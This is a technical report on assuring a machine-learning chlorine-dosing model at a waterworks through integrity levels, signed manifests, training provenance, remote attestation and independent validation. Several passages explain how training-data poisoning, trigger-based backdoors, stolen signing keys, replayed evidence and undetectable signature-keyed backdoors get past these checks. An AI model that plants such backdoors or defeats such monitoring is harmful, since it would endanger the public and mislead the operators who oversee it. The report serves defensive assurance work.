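*Assurance of AI Systems From a Dependability Perspective* (Bloomfield and Rushby, 2024) explains why a very low failure rate is hard to estimate even without an attacker. If engineers know only that a system has run for n hours without failing, the chance that it will run for another n hours without failing is about even. To support a rate of one failure in a billion hours by testing alone, they would need to run it for about 115,000 years. Testing may be able to support a target of 1 in 1,000, but only if the tests are a random sample of the conditions the system will meet in use and the future resembles the past. Bloomfield and Rushby list exposure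 to security threats among the things that can make the future differ from the past.

An attacker can choose inputs that random testing is likely to miss. Suppose the works tests a release on 10,000 randomly chosen sets of readings and finds no dangerous dose. The result supports, with 95% confidence, a failure probability below about 3 in 10,000, which would fall within the level 3 band if the model were a low-demand safety function. If the model has a backdoor triggered by a combination that occurs naturally in one in a million sets of readings, the test had only about a 1% chance of including it. The result is still a fair estimate for ordinary operation, but someone who can falsify the readings can cause a dangerous dose every time.

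Records of past attacks don't provide a better estimate, because a rate based on known incidents would be too low by an unknown amount. RAND reports that most advanced intrusions last for years before anyone discovers them, and many national security experts told its researchers that the vast majority of the highly resourced state attacks they knew of had never become public.

Independence matters because it makes ordinary protections look strong in combination. Suppose a daily hash comparison misses a replaced weights file 1 time in 100, and an alarm for unusual doses misses the effect 1 time in 100. The chance that both fail is:

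```
P(both fail) = P(hash check fails) × P(alarm fails, given that the hash check failed)
```

If the two programs fail independently, the probability that both fail is 0.01 × 0.01, or 1 in 10,000. But both may run under the same administrator account. An intruder who used that account's password to turn off the hash comparison could also turn off the alarm. The second factor then rises to nearly 1, and the probability that both fail rises to about 1 in 100. On the low-demand scale, this moves the pair from the boundary between levels 3 and 4 to the boundary between levels 1 and 2.

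Safety engineers allow for the possibility that one cause, such as a flood that reaches both pumps, will disable several protections. They base this allowance on experience with equipment, whereas an attacker actively looks for the shared weakness. RAND handles the problem without probabilities by requiring two independent layers of security at level 3, four at level 4 and eight at level 5. It also warns that extra spending against one type of attack does not make up for a gap elsewhere, because an attacker can get around excellent protection of the original weights by targeting a less secure copy. Physical separation withstands attack better than most defences, since an intruder on the model server cannot turn off the hard-wired dose limit from there.

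### Grading methods instead of rates

These objections rule out copying the probability bands, but IEC 61508 addresses part of the problem. A programming mistake is present from the start and causes a failure whenever the right conditions occur, whereas a relay can fail because it wears out. The IEC calls failures like the programming mistake's systematic and accepts that there is generally no way to quantify their probability. It chose methods for avoiding and controlling the underlying faults, based on industrial experience and judgement, and requires developers to use them. Developers who meet all the requirements may claim that a safety function achieves its target failure figure, even though nobody has measured the software's failure rate.

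The current software part, from the second edition (IEC, 2010), requires developers to specify the software's "systematic capability", a rating of how well their methods guard against design faults, and sets requirements for each phase of their work. At higher levels, it recommends more techniques and recommends them more strongly. An integrity scale could likewise require stricter controls at each higher level, so nobody would have to estimate how often attacks succeed.

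This is a good defence of a graded scale, but it does not justify reusing IEC's list of methods unchanged. IEC chose them mainly to prevent honest mistakes. A reviewer may notice that a colleague left January's temperature average in the preprocessing code, yet miss a change by someone who knows what reviewers look for. IEC acknowledges this limit in the 2025 draft, which requires engineers to consider malicious and unauthorised actions when they analyse hazards, but has no further binding requirements against them and refers readers to IEC 62443. If a security assessment finds a reasonably foreseeable threat, IEC considers protection against it essential in every relevant phase, from design to maintenance.

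A more basic objection is that little evidence connects stricter methods with fewer failures. Bloomfield and Rushby give a theoretical link. Suppose engineers have examined a system's design so thoroughly that they are 95% confident it contains no faults. If the system then runs for n hours without failing, they can expect about another 10n hours without failure, compared with n if they knew nothing about the design. Testing for 10,000 hours without failure could therefore support a claim about the next 100,000 hours, and the operating record could extend the claim later. However, the 95% is a judgement about how well the methods worked, which is the point in dispute.

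The best practical evidence Bloomfield and Rushby offer is the safety record of commercial aircraft. Regulators require catastrophic failures to be so unlikely that none should occur in the lifetime of all aircraft of a type, or about one in a billion flying hours. Developers cannot run enough tests to confirm that rate, so they rely on strict design methods, and Bloomfield and Rushby argue that the record justifies confidence in those methods. The record is impressive evidence for aviation's whole safety system, in which airlines also report incidents, investigators look into them, and regulators order repairs or ground a fleet, as they did with the Boeing 737 MAX in 2019. It does not separate the effect of strict design from the effect of finding and correcting faults later, or show how much safer a higher level is than the one below it.

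The evidence is weaker still for learned models. Bloomfield and Rushby think engineers cannot currently understand such a model well enough to be confident that it has no faults, because its behaviour comes from training examples and its workings are opaque. The tenfold gain therefore does not apply to the dosing model. Bloomfield and Rushby would trust the model as little as possible and surround it with simpler, conventionally engineered guards, such as the hard-wired dose limit.

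Research on assurance for AI has not filled the gap. *Toward Third-Party Assurance of AI Systems* (Kim, Kuehnert and colleagues, 2026) presents a method for outsiders to rate both how an organisation built an AI system and how well the system performs. Kim and colleagues tried it on a document-tagging tool and a tool for allocating housing assistance, and interviewed six experts. The early results were favourable, but the method relies on the widely accepted premise that a better process causes better outcomes. The study did not try to establish this, which Kim and colleagues say would take long-term studies in several fields.

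The premise is plausible, and an operator who waits for proof will have to choose controls without any scale. But a level that grades methods is a record of what people did. The works could say that it met every requirement for level 3, but it could not use that to estimate the probability of a corrupted release as, for example, 1 in 1,000.

### Why one number can mislead

A single level also hides where a system is weak. IEC 62443 reduces this problem by allowing a separate level for each of seven "foundational requirements", which IEC (2019) lists in part 4-2. The waterworks might use these separate levels to compare three servers for its dosing model. The figures below are invented, and level 0 means no particular protection.

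| Foundational requirement | Target | Server A | Server B | Server C |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Identification and authentication control | 3 | 3 | 2 | 3 |
| Use control (what each user may do) | 3 | 3 | 2 | 3 |
| System integrity | 3 | 3 | 2 | 0 |
| Data confidentiality | 1 | 1 | 2 | 3 |
| Restricted data flow | 3 | 3 | 2 | 3 |
| Timely response to events | 2 | 2 | 2 | 3 |
| Resource availability | 2 | 2 | 2 | 3 |
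| Average | 2.4 | 2.4 | 2.0 | 2.6 |
| Lowest | 1 | 1 | 2 | 0 |

Server C has the best average but no protection against unauthorised changes, which are the works' main concern. A buyer who compares the servers by their lowest figures would choose server B, which misses the target on four requirements. Server A is the only one that meets every target. Its lowest figure is poor because of confidentiality, where the works has decided that level 1 is enough.

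The servers can be compared only because the works set its targets first. Another operator might care more about confidentiality, perhaps because its model contains a customer's trade secrets, and could reasonably reject server A.

Even the separate figure for system integrity covers only part of what the waterworks needs. It measures protection against unauthorised changes to the control system, which is integrity in the narrow sense. It does not show that the approved release was clean from the start.

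## Attestation: proving which model is running and how it was made

Comparing a release with the approved copy can miss tampering, because an intruder who can replace the weights on the model server can often replace the approved copy too. Attestation makes the comparison harder to fake by supplying signed evidence, which another party checks, of what software or model is running or how it was made. Engineers build it from hashes, signatures, a log and, where the stakes justify it, a processor that signs reports about the software it runs.

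### A signature over the whole release

A cryptographic hash function computes the hashes that are used to detect an altered file. SHA-256, a common choice, always produces a 256-bit hash, and nobody knows a practical way to construct a second file with the same hash.

A release consists of many files. CoSAI's *Signing ML Artifacts* (2025), from an industry group called the Coalition for Secure AI, recommends collecting their hashes in one list, a manifest, and signing the list:

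```
M = { (name₁, H(file₁)), …, (nameₙ, H(fileₙ)) }
σ = Sign(private key, M)
```

The check succeeds only if the signature σ is valid and every file matches its entry in M. Signing each file separately would be weaker. In the earlier example, January's preprocessing code stayed on the server with February's weights. Both files were genuine, so both could have had valid signatures. February's manifest contains the hash of February's code, so January's code would fail the check.

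A manifest protects only the files in it. CoSAI mentions weights, configuration files, training logs and tokenizers, which split text into units for a language model. The waterworks would also need to list its preprocessing code, thresholds and software libraries. The chlorine target is harder to sign because operators may have good reasons to adjust it during a shift, and each change would need a new signature. The waterworks could instead sign a permitted range, say 0.4 to 0.6 milligrams per litre. An operator could then choose 0.45 without a new signature, but software that enforces the range would reject 0.3.

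A hash does not show who approved a file, so the approver signs the manifest with a private key, and anyone with the matching public key can check the signature. According to NVIDIA's *Model Signature Verification*, the company's software compares checksums of downloaded files automatically, and customers can verify the signature separately. The person checking must also know whose signature to expect, because an intruder could sign altered files with their own key and the signature would still be valid. IBM, for example, names the account that should have signed its Granite models.

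CoSAI describes signed claims about a model's hash, how the model was made, and its properties, such as a test score. Each signature ties the claim to an identity, and the user decides whether to believe that identity. A signer who makes a false claim loses credibility. This may deter a company that publishes models to thousands of customers from making false claims, but it gives little assurance to a waterworks whose only signer is its own engineering manager.

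CoSAI advises producers to sign a model as early as possible and again at publication, because an insider could alter it between the end of training and publication. Users should check the signature on download and again just before loading the model. NVIDIA signs just before it publishes to its catalogue, so that signature alone cannot reveal tampering between training and publication. Signing tools are available. Maruseac, Wickens and colleagues (2025) announced a common signature format from the Open Source Security Foundation, and CoSAI reports that every model NVIDIA has published in its catalogue since March 2025 has had a signature in that format.

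### Keys and the log

If the private key sits on the model server, an intruder can alter the weights and sign them again. *Model Signing*, the software that implements the format, can use a key held in a separate hardware device. CoSAI also describes short-lived certificates, which limit how long a stolen signing key is useful. However, a thief who has the signer's login password may be able to obtain a new certificate. The works can also require two people to release a signature (dual authorisation).

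A log makes misuse of the key visible. Such logs commonly use a Merkle tree, in which software hashes the entries, then hashes those hashes together in pairs until one root hash remains. Editing an old entry changes the root, so anyone who kept an earlier root can detect the edit. The waterworks approves twelve releases a year, so a release signed with the stolen key would appear in the log as a thirteenth. If the thief keeps it out of the log, a server that accepts only logged releases will reject it. Someone must read the log to notice the extra entry, ideally the person whose key was used.

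Outsiders could see from a public log when the works updates its dosing model. An internal log avoids this, but the administrator who runs it could delete an entry and rebuild the whole tree. The works could send each new root to a neighbouring utility or its regulator. The recipient would learn almost nothing from the 256-bit number but could use it to expose a rewritten log.

### Signed records of training

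A signature on finished weights says nothing about where they came from. Spoczynski, Melara and Szyller of Intel Labs describe a way to record this in *Atlas* (2025). They set seven requirements:

- Verifiers can detect changes to any dataset, model or other component.
- Every transformation of a model produces a signed record.
- Verifiers can trace the model's history and notice a missing or misplaced step.
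- Isolation protects the training system from interference.
- Owners control who can see their data and models.
- The method works with any training pipeline.
- It adds little computing time or storage.

A client program runs beside the training software. It hashes whatever enters and leaves a step, records the software and settings, and signs the result. Each record also includes the hashes of the records for its inputs, which links the steps into a chain:

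```
record₂ = Sign(key, H(inputs), H(outputs), software and settings, H(record₁))
```

At the waterworks, the chain would run from the export of historian data through cleaning and training to testing. In the earlier example, a library update turned missing turbidity readings into zeros. The records for that month would show the new library version, so an investigator could find the first release it affected. The verifier would use the records to stop that release only if the works had told it which library version to expect.

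C2PA's *Guidance for Artificial Intelligence and Machine Learning* recommends provenance records for the dataset and separate ones for each partition, such as the training and test sets, because an attacker can poison a model by changing how the data is divided or even the order in which the software presents it. The guidance also recommends separate records for checkpoints, the snapshots that developers save during training.

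Spoczynski and colleagues built a prototype that connects to Kubeflow, a common system for running machine-learning pipelines. It writes its records in C2PA's format, stores them in an append-only log and uses Intel processors that can isolate and attest a virtual machine. They tested it while fine-tuning two language models, BERT and a model that ranks search results. The prototype added less than 8% to training time in every test, and most of the added time was spent writing the records. Verification time grew in proportion to model size, and caching and parallel checks reduced it by up to half.

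These measurements are preliminary, and the security analysis is based on the design, not on attempted attacks. If the waterworks needed an hour to retrain, 8% would add less than five minutes a month. The percentage could be much higher for a model that trains in ten seconds, but the delay would hardly be noticeable. A bigger obstacle is that Atlas depends on a trustworthy log and verifier, although it can cope with a dishonest computing provider or model host. At a small utility, one administrator may run the training server, the log and the verifier.

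### Evidence from the running machine

A valid signature on a stored file does not show that the server loaded that file. The usual terms for checking what a server has loaded come from *Remote ATtestation procedureS (RATS) Architecture*, published by the Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF), which develops internet standards. An attester produces evidence about itself, a verifier checks the evidence against a policy, and a relying party uses the result to decide whether to trust the attester. At the waterworks, the attester is the model server, the verifier is a separate computer, and the relying party is a gateway that controls whether the model's proposals reach the PLC.

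Ordinary software cannot reliably report which model is running, because an intruder who controls the operating system can make it report the approved file's hash regardless of which file it has loaded. Some processors therefore provide a trusted execution environment, a protected area of memory that the host's operating system cannot read or alter. The processor measures the software that starts there and signs a report with a key that the manufacturer built into the chip.

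Evidence must also be fresh. An intruder could record Monday's valid report, replace the weights on Tuesday and send Monday's report again. To prevent this, the verifier sends a nonce, a random number that it uses only once, and the attester must include it in the signed report. Monday's report contains Monday's nonce, so the verifier rejects it. A May 2026 IETF draft, *Freshness for Remote Attestation in Cert*, describes two arrangements, in which the relying party either creates the nonce and gives it to the verifier, or receives the nonce back in the verifier's result and checks it there.

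Most current systems check a machine only when it starts. *A Framework for Continuous Remote Attestation in Confidential Computing Environments* (Spina, Warner and colleagues, 2026) proposes repeating the check for as long as the software runs. The evidence has three layers. The platform layer covers the processor and firmware, the image layer covers the installed software and model files, and the runtime layer covers the operating system's core and the behaviour of programs, such as unexpected network connections. Operators can adopt the layers gradually, starting with the platform alone.

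The default interval for runtime checks is 60 seconds. If no evidence arrives for twice the chosen interval, the system reports a failure, so an intruder cannot hide by blocking the reports. For industrial control, Spina and colleagues say that checking more often than the control cycle adds no security and may disturb time-critical software. The dosing model runs on a five-minute cycle. If it were checked every five minutes, the system would report a failure after ten minutes without evidence, leaving 30 of the 40 minutes before the first affected water reaches a customer.

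Repeated checks still do not cover everything in memory. Weight files can exceed 100 gigabytes, so Spina and colleagues avoid hashing them at every start. Instead, they encrypt the files so that decryption fails if anyone has altered them. Once the weights are in memory, the runtime layer monitors programs and the operating system, not the weights themselves. Spina and colleagues acknowledge that these monitors would miss an attack that changes only data, without changing which code runs. Altering a weight or alarm threshold in memory would be such an attack. The dosing model is small enough that the works could hash the weights and settings in memory at every check.

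MITRE's *Framework for Continuous Remote Attestation* is a public review draft that sets out requirements rather than measurements. MITRE, a non-profit organisation that runs research centres for the US government, took comments on it until 31 August 2026. Two of the partners in the working group, Fr0ntierX and Invary, provide products for continuous attestation and runtime checking, so they have a commercial interest in operators wanting more than a check at start-up.

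### One model load at the waterworks

Suppose the model server restarts on the morning of 1 February. In this example, the release goes from a stored file to accepted evidence in six steps.

1. The processor measures the firmware. Each program then measures the next one before starting it, up to the loader that will read the model.
2. The loader reads the release into memory, hashes every file and compares the hashes with the manifest. It also checks the approver's signature and the entry in the log.
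3. The verifier sends the server a nonce.
4. The processor signs a report that contains the measurements, the manifest's hash, the nonce and the public key of the server's network connection.
5. The verifier checks the processor's signature against the manufacturer's certificates, compares the contents with the approved values and signs a result of "pass".
6. The gateway confirms that the proposals arrive over the connection named in the report, and begins to pass them to the PLC.

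The loader hashes the copy in memory because someone could swap the file on disk after it was checked. The network key in step 4 prevents a relay attack, in which a genuine server supplies the evidence while a different computer sends the doses. The verifier also needs a record of which release is current, because January's files have a valid signature too. Rejecting old versions is part of tested rollback.

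The approved values deserve as much protection as the signing key. Spina and colleagues warn that a misconfigured or altered verifier could sign false passes with full authority, and they suggest including a hash of the verifier's policy in the evidence. They also prevent a customer's administrator from overriding the software vendor's reference values for the operating system. The works could likewise prevent the engineer who installs releases from editing the list of approved ones.

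### When a check fails

In MITRE's draft, if the platform or image layer fails, the server immediately loses its trusted status and access to its decryption keys, and staff should rebuild it rather than repair it in place. The runtime layer can also raise an alert without withdrawing trust, which gives operators time to learn what normal behaviour looks like.

A waterworks must keep adding chlorine when a check fails, whereas a cloud service can stop while staff rebuild a machine. A failed check should therefore end the model's control of the setpoint but leave the pump running under a fallback. The responses below are illustrative.

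| Failed check | Possible harmless cause | Possible hostile cause | First response |
|---|---|---|---|
| A file does not match the manifest | Disk fault, or a patch nobody added to the approved list | Replaced weights | Switch to the fallback and keep the file for investigators |
| The signature comes from an unexpected key | The approver has a new key | An intruder signed a release | Switch to the fallback and telephone the approver |
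| The nonce is wrong | Two requests overlapped | Replay of old evidence | Ask once more, then switch |
| No evidence for ten minutes | Network fault | Someone blocked the reports | Switch to the fallback and inspect the server |

This arrangement lets an attacker take the model out of service by corrupting a single byte. That is usually better than letting the attacker choose the dose, but only if the works can run safely without the model. Frequent false failures are a more ordinary danger. If every library patch stops the model, staff may well find a way to turn the check off.

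### A model poisoned before anyone signs it

A successful check is evidence that the server loaded the bytes the approver signed. The training records add evidence that particular software made those bytes from particular inputs, and the processor's report adds evidence that a genuine chip was running known software. None of this shows that the data were true or that the doses are right. CoSAI says signing does not guarantee a model's performance or robustness, and Spina and colleagues place training-data poisoning outside their framework's scope.

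Suppose the earlier tampering with last winter's records happens in August, and staff retrain the model on 1 September with every control described above in place.

| Step | Signed claim | Is it true? |
|---|---|---|
| Export | The dataset has this hash | Yes, it is the hash of the edited records |
| Training | The approved script made these weights from that dataset | Yes |
| Testing | The average error is 0.05 milligrams per litre | Yes, measured against edited test records |
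| Approval | The engineering manager approved this release | Yes |
| Loading | The server is running this release | Yes |

Every claim is true, but the model is still dangerous. When the river turns cold and cloudy, the gateway accepts 288 fresh, valid reports a day from a server that adds too little chlorine. A signed test score would not help if the test records, even clean ones, contained few examples of the trigger. *AI Sandboxes* (Singh, Mahmoud and Murillo, 2026) cites research on robot-control models that performed well on ordinary tasks but had backdoors that changed the robot's actions when a trigger appeared.

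Signing a poisoned model can make matters worse if managers read "verified" as "safe". But signatures can also make poisoning harder if the works applies them earlier. Suppose it hashes and signs each day's records at midnight. The August edit to a January record would then fail a comparison with the signed hash at export. The attacker would have to alter the record on the day itself or falsify the measurement, which leaves hours for the attack instead of seven months.

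C2PA suggests that signatures traceable to the sensing device can provide assurance about a model's inputs. They can show that a turbidity reading came from the right sensor, but a sensor covered in slime may still give a wrong reading. Signing data early does not correct such errors. The chlorine probe that read 0.1 too high all winter would produce incorrect records with valid signatures.

The records are most useful after someone discovers the poisoning. The works can then search for every release whose chain contains the hash of the edited dataset, to identify which releases to withdraw and which earlier ones did not use the edited data. Without the chain, staff would have to suspect every release since the historian was last known to be sound. Preventing the bad release requires testing the data and the model's behaviour, which is the job of independent validation.

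### Old controllers and isolated sites

Many controllers have no trusted hardware and cannot produce signed evidence. Spina and colleagues propose protecting the computers around them: gateways between business and control networks, historians, and newer controllers at the edge of the network. At the waterworks, the model server and gateway could produce evidence without any change to the old PLC. This would protect the route through the gateway, but an intruder who reached the PLC by another route could still change the dose without invalidating the evidence.

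A separate computer could also read the model server's disk and compare hashes, which requires no special processor. This is much cheaper and would catch both the wrong file after a restart and the engineer's Friday-evening replacement. It is weaker against an intruder who controls the operating system, who can show the checking computer the approved files and load others. The cheaper check may well be enough for a model that only suggests maintenance dates.

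Newer equipment also has gaps in its support for attestation. Spoczynski and colleagues found that support for attesting graphics processors was still limited, and that older scheduling software for large computing clusters often cannot supply the detailed monitoring Atlas needs. A small dosing model can run without graphics processors, but a language model usually needs them.

Remote sites may lose their connection for hours, so with a ten-minute limit between reports, every long outage would count as a failure. Spina and colleagues place the part that appraises evidence inside or beside the protected environment, so the site only has to send the signed verdict. A remote dosing station could therefore check its own model every five minutes, act on the result locally and report when the link returns. Spina and colleagues also suggest MQTT, a lightweight messaging protocol that suits intermittent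 connections.

The station's checks rely on information that can go out of date. If a thief steals the approver's key on Monday and the station next connects on Friday, it will accept the thief's signatures for four days unless someone visits with an updated list. Evidence from some processors can be traced directly to the manufacturer's published root certificate, while other routes need an online service run by the manufacturer or a cloud provider. Spina and colleagues do not rank these routes, but operators of an isolated station have good reason to prefer one that works offline.

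### Stolen keys and physical attacks

Hardware key storage, short-lived certificates and a log reduce but do not eliminate the harm from a stolen signing key. A thief who signs a release at night could have it running before anyone reads the log in the morning. The works could make the server wait 24 hours after a new log entry before it loads the release. That delay is acceptable for a monthly update but not for an urgent correction, so the works would need a separate emergency procedure.

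The key inside the processor is a different problem, because the works did not create it and cannot replace it with one of its own. In 2025 academic researchers published physical attacks on secure processors, in which someone with access to a server attaches equipment to the connection between processor and memory. Some of the attacks exposed keys that processors use to sign evidence. An attacker with such a key could produce convincing reports for software running without protection.

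Both frameworks exclude physical attacks. Spoczynski and colleagues treat defences against them as an addition to Atlas, and Spina and colleagues leave them to the cloud provider's physical security. Relying on the provider is reasonable for a customer of a large, guarded data centre. But a waterworks that keeps the server on its own premises has to secure it itself, and the people with keys to the room may include the insiders it is worried about.

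If the hardware identifies individual processors, the works can limit the damage by accepting evidence only from those it has registered. A key taken from another chip of the same model would then be useless. The works can also fit locks and tamper seals, and rely less on the processor's reports at unattended stations. The reports remain useful against an intruder who gets in through the remote-access software, because that intruder cannot attach equipment to the memory.

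## Independent validation: who checks a model and what checking can show

When someone edits the winter records in August and staff retrain the model on them, every signature in the chain is still valid. The works can catch the bad release only by comparing its doses with evidence the attacker did not alter. In independent validation, people who did not build the release, and do not answer to those who did, make this comparison before the release goes into service.

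In software engineering, "validation" means an independent assessment of whether a system meets its users' needs. *Assuring the Machine Learning Lifecycle* (Ashmore, Calinescu and Paterson, 2019) explains that machine-learning developers use the word for the frequent checks that a development team makes during training to tune the model. If a supplier quotes a "validation accuracy" of 98%, the figure probably comes from the team that built the model.

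Verification checks whether something meets its written specification. Bloomfield and Rushby note that verification, unlike validation, can in principle be perfectly accurate. Suppose the works specifies that 99% of doses must be within 0.1 milligrams per litre of a reference dose. An engineer can verify this by counting. Validation checks whether the rule keeps the water safe. This rule does not, because the water is cold and cloudy for 2% of the year, and a release could underdose for half of that time and still pass.

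Bloomfield and Rushby also list a verification task called innocuity, which means showing that any part of a system that serves no requirement does no unacceptable harm. A backdoor is such a part. In conventional software, a reviewer can ask which requirement each function serves. Nobody can match the weights of a neural network to requirements in this way, which is a large part of why backdoors are hard to find.

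An audit compares a system with criteria set beforehand. Kim and colleagues say that audits focus on outcomes and mostly take place after deployment, while assurance also covers the process and continues throughout a system's life. For example, an auditor might confirm in December that all twelve releases had signed test reports without testing any doses.

### Another person, department or organisation

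IEC 61508 requires a functional safety assessment, in which assessors judge whether a plant's safety functions are adequate. According to *Functional Safety Assessments*, by the plant automation supplier Yokogawa, at least one assessment must take place before start-up, and how independent the assessors must be depends on the highest safety integrity level (SIL) that the system requires. As the level rises, the minimum goes from an independent person to an independent department and then to an independent organisation. At some levels, two of these are allowed, and the stricter one is preferred for new or complex designs.

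The 1998 edition of the IEC standard has separate clauses for validation, verification and assessment, and applies its tables of minimum independence to assessment. An operator who uses the same three degrees of independence to validate a model release is therefore borrowing the idea. The right-hand columns below illustrate this for the waterworks.

| Who checks the release | What this protects against | What it leaves open |
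|---|---|---|
| Another person | Slips and blind spots of the engineer who trained the model | A manager they share, who wants the release out by Friday |
| Another department | Pressure from the manager responsible for the model | Assumptions the whole company shares, such as trust in the historian |
| Another organisation | The company's own habits and interests | Poor access to data, and the wish to keep a paying client |

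A unit inside a company can sometimes count as an independent organisation. Omron's *Is There Any Correlation Between The Level Of Independence Required*, which reproduces IEC guidance, says that a skilled internal unit may qualify if its management and resources are separate from those of the developers. Other companies have to hire outsiders even to supply an independent person. A plant whose three engineers all help to train the dosing model would be in that position.

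Kim and colleagues prefer third parties because internal checkers may have a conflict of interest, but acknowledge that outsiders may not get the data they need. They define a third party as anyone outside the team that designs, develops and deploys the system. An engineer from another department could meet that definition, so a buyer who wants an independent organisation should say so in the contract.

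None of the three degrees helps much if the validator only reads a report, because an insider who poisons the training data can also write a convincing account of the tests. The validator has to load the release on a separate computer and run the tests again.

### Test data that the builders have not touched

If a consultant from another company tests the September release on an export from the historian, they will find normal errors and recommend approval. Their evidence is not independent of the works, even though they are, because the test data comes from the works' own historian.

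Ashmore and colleagues describe a verification data set that engineers produce separately from the training data. It can include cases chosen to test a particular point, even if they would be unsuitable for training. At the waterworks, the validator could collect water samples, measure in a laboratory how much chlorine each one needs, and store the results where the works' staff cannot change them.

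Validation need not take many samples. Ten laboratory results from cold, cloudy water would probably expose the poisoned release described earlier, whose error in those conditions was six times the normal error. A random sample from the whole year would need about 500 results to include ten from those conditions, and the average error would still hide most of the damage. The validator should therefore choose samples from each set of conditions and report the error for each set separately.

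The validator needs last winter's results because the river is too warm in September to test the model under winter conditions. Custody of those results matters because they are useful only if nobody at the works could have edited them in August. The validator could have sent a hash of the results to the regulator in the spring to prove that they existed by then and have not changed since.

Test cases also become less reliable with reuse. If the developers learn which samples the model got wrong, they can adjust the model until it gets those samples right, and the next score will look better than it should. To limit this, the validator can tell the developers the error for each set of conditions, keep the samples secret and replace some every few months.

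Comparing the dosing model's doses with those of a second model will not expose errors in the historian if both models learn from it. Both would learn from the probe that read 0.1 too high all winter, and they would agree on the wrong dose. Bloomfield and Rushby accept that systems with diverse components are generally more reliable than systems with one. But it is hard to show how much diversity helps in a particular case, because some situations are hard for every model and can make all of them fail together. A disagreement between the two models is still worth investigating, since at least one of them must be wrong. A formula that chemists derive from laboratory tests would be a better comparison for the dosing model because it does not depend on the historian.

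Banerjee and Aarne suggest that governments buy language models from several developers and use them to check each other's work. This would help if an attacker had compromised one developer, but it would help less against poisoned text on the public internet, because several developers might collect the same text.

### From simulation to the working plant

CISA and its partners advise operators to begin on equipment built for testing, where simple simulations can be repeated quickly. Operators should then move to more realistic systems that are still separate from production, including hardware in the loop, in which real control equipment runs against a simulated process. The agencies recommend putting the model into production for further tests only after sufficient testing on those systems. At the waterworks, the sequence might have four stages.

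1. In simulation, the validator replays laboratory cases and invented extremes through the whole release, including its preprocessing code and settings. This stage can reveal wrong doses but not how the PLC will respond to them.
2. With hardware in the loop, a spare PLC receives the proposals and controls a simulated pump and pipe, with the real 40-minute delay. Engineers can cut the network cable, freeze a sensor reading or send a dose in the wrong units without affecting anyone's water.
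3. In a shadow trial, the model receives live readings and its proposals go into a log, while the existing controls set the dose. This can reveal faults that the simulation left out, such as a turbidity sensor that sends no data during cleaning.
4. In a supervised trial, the model controls the dose within narrow limits while an operator watches. The works might allow it to move the dose by no more than 0.1 milligrams per litre from the conventional setting, and only during the day.

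CISA and its partners note that virtual controllers can speed up testing when physical effects do not matter, but warn operators against exposing production data in test systems. The works could heed that warning by giving the test computer a read-only copy of the data and no connection to the plant.

The shadow trial cannot show how the water would respond to the model's proposed doses, because the existing controls set the dose. If the model slowly overcorrects after each change in chlorine, the log may look reasonable because the readings never reflect the model's mistakes. Only the hardware test and the supervised trial feed the effects of the model's doses back into its readings.

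Every retraining produces new weights, so the old test results come from a model that is no longer in use. CISA and its partners recommend validating models in simulation before deployment and regularly afterwards, but they do not specify which tests to repeat after each kind of change. The table lists a suggested minimum for the waterworks.

| Change since the last release | Tests to repeat |
|---|---|
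| New weights from the usual script and sensors | Data checks, laboratory cases, simulation and a short shadow trial |
| New preprocessing code or software library | The same tests, plus hardware in the loop |
| New threshold or chlorine target only | Simulation and hardware in the loop, with the new setting in place |
| New sensor, new type of model or new source of water | The full sequence, including the supervised trial |

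Comparing the new release with the previous one is quick and reveals a lot. The validator runs both on the same inputs and asks for an explanation wherever the doses differ by more than, say, 0.1 milligrams per litre. An attacker could stay below that limit by shifting the winter dose by 0.03 a month, which adds up to 0.30 in ten months. The validator should therefore also compare each release with a fixed one that is at least a year old.

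### What a clean test run is worth

Suppose a release gives a dangerous dose with probability p on each trial, and the trials are independent. The chance of n trials without a failure is (1 − p)ⁿ. To claim with 95% confidence that the true probability is below p, the validator needs enough trials that a release as bad as p would get through them all no more than 5% of the time:

```
(1 − p)ⁿ ≤ 0.05     so     n ≥ ln(0.05) / ln(1 − p)
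```

The last column below shows how long the waterworks would take to collect that many live proposals at 288 a day.

| Claimed limit on failure probability | Trials needed, with no failures | Time at 288 a day |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100 | 299 | 1 day |
| 1 in 1,000 | 2,995 | 10 days |
| 1 in 10,000 | 29,956 | 104 days |
| 1 in 100,000 | 299,572 | Nearly 3 years |

The works retrains its model every month, so no release lasts long enough for 29,956 live trials. Thirty days of trials would yield only 8,640, enough to support a limit of about 1 in 2,900. Trials of earlier releases do not count because those releases had different weights. The works could retrain less often, collect more of its evidence in simulation, or accept a weaker claim and rely more on the hard-wired limit, which stops only overdoses.

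The live figures also overstate the evidence. Readings taken five minutes apart are nearly the same, so ten days of them in July are effectively one long observation of warm, clear water and provide far fewer than 2,995 independent trials. Bloomfield and Rushby point out that using the system "randomly" does not produce the random sample of operating conditions that such a claim needs. The test equipment must also reproduce the real environment, and the test oracle, the means of deciding whether each result is a failure, must be correct. After the August poisoning, the oracle would be the edited records, so the release could pass 29,956 trials and still be wrong in all of those with cold, cloudy water, roughly 600 in a representative sample.

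If the validator decides in advance to allow one failure, the number of trials required for a failure rate of 1 in 1,000 rises from 2,995 to about 4,740. That is a smaller increase than Bloomfield and Rushby describe when they say the number becomes astronomical once any trial fails. In practice, though, developers would normally retrain a release that gave a dangerous dose, and the count would return to zero.

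The validator must record every attempt. A release exactly as bad as the claimed limit has a 5% chance of passing. If developers submit ten such releases, each with fresh trials, the chance that at least one passes is about 40%. A report that mentions only the successful attempt would mislead readers about the model, even if it described that test accurately.

The formula also shows why testing cannot confirm that two very reliable models fail independently. If each fails once in 10,000 trials and their failures are independent, both will fail together about once in 100 million trials. Confirming that rate would take about 300 million trials, or some 2,800 years of dosing proposals. Bloomfield and Rushby think testers can at least establish modest confidence in independence, or find signs that it is absent.

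Even 29,956 well-chosen trials would probably miss the one-in-a-million trigger described earlier. The chance that they include it is:

```
1 − (1 − 0.000001)²⁹⁹⁵⁶ ≈ 0.03
```

Testers would need about 3 million trials for a 95% chance of including the trigger. If the attacker plans to falsify the sensor readings and chooses values that never occur naturally, representative trials will never include the trigger, however many are run.

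### Searching for a backdoor on purpose

A validator who suspects a backdoor can search for it directly. In a black-box search, the validator submits inputs and studies the outputs. A white-box search also uses the model's weights and internal calculations. Banerjee and Aarne consider black-box searches unlikely to uncover even basic backdoors in large models, and say that white-box methods can often detect backdoors that black-box searches miss.

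*Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models* (Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues, 2022) proves that black-box testing can fail to find a backdoor. In one of the paper's constructions, the altered model checks for a valid digital signature hidden in the input. It gives the attacker's answer if the signature is present and behaves exactly like the original model otherwise. A tester who can only submit inputs would have to forge a signature to find any difference. The proof assumes that secure digital signatures exist and that the tester has a realistic amount of computing time. Someone who can read the model may still notice the part that checks signatures.

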